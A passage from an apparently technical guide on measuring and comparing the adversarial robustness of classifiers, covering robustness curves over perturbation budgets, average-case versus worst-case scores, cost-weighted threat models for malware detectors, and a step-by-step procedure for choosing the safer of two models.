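All these comparisons so far use a single budget, and the winner at one budget may lose at another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting a classifier's error under attack against every value of ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used such curves to compare CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture but different training. This is the share of test images that each network got wrong under attack, for ℓ∞ budgets:

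| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training on a provable bound | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Large margins in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training produced the best of these networks at a budget of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Researchers use all three budgets for CIFAR-10, so someone promoting almost any of these methods could choose a budget that makes it look good. Risse and colleagues examined 22 conference papers on robustness and found that 12 reported only one budget.

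They also prove that two classifiers' curves can cross arbitrarily many times. For any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second.

Like other attack results, measured curves can understate the true error, because a failed attack lowers the measured error. To prove that two curves cross, a defender needs error intervals that don't overlap at two different budgets, with one classifier's interval higher at the first budget and the other's higher at the second.

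Scionis and colleagues rank models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy, so they don't have to choose a budget. They divide each area by that of an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best model in the pool for that image. The divisor is the same for all models, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The area is the attacks' estimate of the average minimum distortion, with misclassified images counted as zero.

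A model can get a high average by being very robust where it hardly matters. If half of a model's inputs have a minimum distortion of 0 and half have 10, its average is 5, which is higher than the average of a model where every input has 4. In results from Scionis and colleagues, one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 70.3% at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and another had 58.9%. The second model scored slightly higher by area, at 60.4% of the ideal compared with 59.5%, because it did better at larger budgets.

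It is usually better to decide which budgets matter and compare the curves over that range. The data put an upper limit on the range. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two samples with different labels and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Accuracy and robustness start to conflict at half this distance, not at the full distance, where they place it, because an adversary can then move both samples to the same midpoint, where the classifier can't give both correct answers. For the traffic signs, half the distance is 0.035, or about 9/255, so a budget of 0.3 would make no sense, although it is reasonable for MNIST.

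The curves can also reveal training aimed at a particular budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, one network's error started to rise faster at about 0.1, the budget its developers had trained it for. This could mean training had moved the boundary just beyond the tested distance, which improves a benchmark result but gives little protection against a slightly stronger adversary.

### Worst case or average case?

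A worst-case score makes sense because adversaries choose their inputs. A gradient-based attack may quickly find a change that random noise would almost never produce.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, argue that this yes-or-no view leaves out useful information. If 1% of the points around one input change the answer, and 99% of the points around another do, both inputs count as vulnerable. Their measure is the probability that the answer stays the same under random noise:

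$$p_\sigma(x)=\Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\text{ gives the same class as } f(x)\big].$$

Estimating this probability by sampling took about 10,000 noisy copies per image for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Han and colleagues derive formulas for it instead. For a linear classifier with two classes, the probability is $\Phi(D/\sigma)$, where $D$ is the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $D$ equals $\sigma$, the prediction stays the same 84% of the time. With more classes, they combine the distances to all the boundaries in a multivariate normal distribution, which avoids counting a noisy copy twice when it crosses two boundaries. For neural networks, their simplest estimator replaces each distance with the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. This estimator becomes less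 accurate as the noise grows or the boundary becomes more curved.

For linear classifiers with two classes, the worst-case and average-case scores always give the same ranking, because both depend only on $D$. For neural networks they can disagree. Suppose noise changes model X's answer once in a million tries, but X has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.1. Noise changes model Y's answer in 5% of tries, but Y's nearest adversarial example is at 0.5. X is the better choice for a camera that has a noisy sensor but no attackers, and Y is better if someone is trying to fool the camera. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly argues for a probabilistic standard when inputs come from a non-hostile source. Han and colleagues recommend average-case scores for debugging and for understanding models and datasets, and say that security motivates worst-case scores.

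Even $S_{\text{share}}$ is partly an average, because it takes the worst change to each input but then averages over the inputs. This suits an adversary who has to alter particular inputs, such as photographs that other people upload. A fraudster who needs only one forged document to pass can also choose which document to alter. If an adversary could flip the classifier's decision on 1% of inputs, and the fraudster has 500 to choose from, there is a 99% chance that at least one will work. A low quantile of the safe radii is more informative for this kind of adversary, and a defender should set $q$ low enough to reflect how many inputs the adversary can try.

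### When some changes cost more than others

Norms treat every feature alike, which is reasonable for pixels but not for many security problems. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, describe how malware differs from images. An attacker can change any pixel and still have a valid picture, but changing an arbitrary byte of a program may make it crash. Many features are also discrete, so there is no obvious way to decide, for example, whether replacing a system call that writes to a file with one that reads a file is a smaller change than replacing it with one that writes to the system registry. It is also much easier to add text to the end of a program file than to add system calls without breaking the program, which takes special tools.

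A defender can replace the norm with a cost, $\sum_i c_i|\delta_i|$, where $c_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit, and treat impossible changes as infinitely expensive. For a linear classifier, the cheapest way to erase a margin of $m$ then costs

$$\frac{m}{\max_i |w_i|/c_i}.$$

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two malware detectors each have a margin of 6 on some program. The attacker can lower it by adding text strings, at a cost of 1 each, or system calls, at a cost of 10 each:

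| Detector | Effect of a string | Effect of a call | Fewest changes | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

P is the safer detector against an attacker who minimises effort, because beating it takes six strings or two calls, and either option takes more effort than the three strings needed to beat Q. Q looks safer if we only count changes, since P can be beaten with two and Q needs three.

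Someone has to choose the costs, and a small change to them could reverse the ranking again. Here P stays ahead as long as a call costs more than 1.5 times as much as a string, so the defender doesn't need an exact cost if every plausible value is well above that. A mistake about which changes are possible is more serious. Including changes that would break the program only makes the ceiling pessimistic, but if the threat model leaves out a low-cost change that works, the classifier's true susceptibility could exceed the ceiling.

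### Choosing between two models

A defender could put all this into practice as follows:

1. Before testing either model, write down which changes the adversary can make, what they cost, the range of plausible budgets, and whether the adversary can choose the starting input.
2. Choose the score to match: the share of flippable inputs if the adversary has to alter particular inputs, a low quantile of safe radii if the adversary can pick the easiest, and an average-case score if there is no adversary.
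3. Collect at least 1,000 labelled, unaltered inputs that neither model trained on. Measure both models' accuracy, overall and for each important class, and reject a model that isn't accurate enough for the job.
4. Run the same verifiers on both models, with distances measured on the original inputs. Count an input as safe if any of the verifiers certifies it, and record the ceilings at several budgets.
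5. If the task has a fixed security requirement and one model's ceiling meets it, that model is acceptable. Stop here if an acceptable model is all that the task needs.
6. Otherwise, attack both models with the same set of attacks, including one that neither model trained on and one that doesn't use gradients. Record the floors at the same budgets.
7. Choose the model whose ceiling is below the other's floor throughout the plausible range, by more than sampling error could explain. If the order reverses within the range, choose according to the budgets that the adversary is most likely to have.
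8. If the intervals overlap, spend any remaining time on tighter proofs for the model that looks safer and stronger attacks on the other. If they still overlap, treat the security comparison as undecided and choose on accuracy, speed or price.
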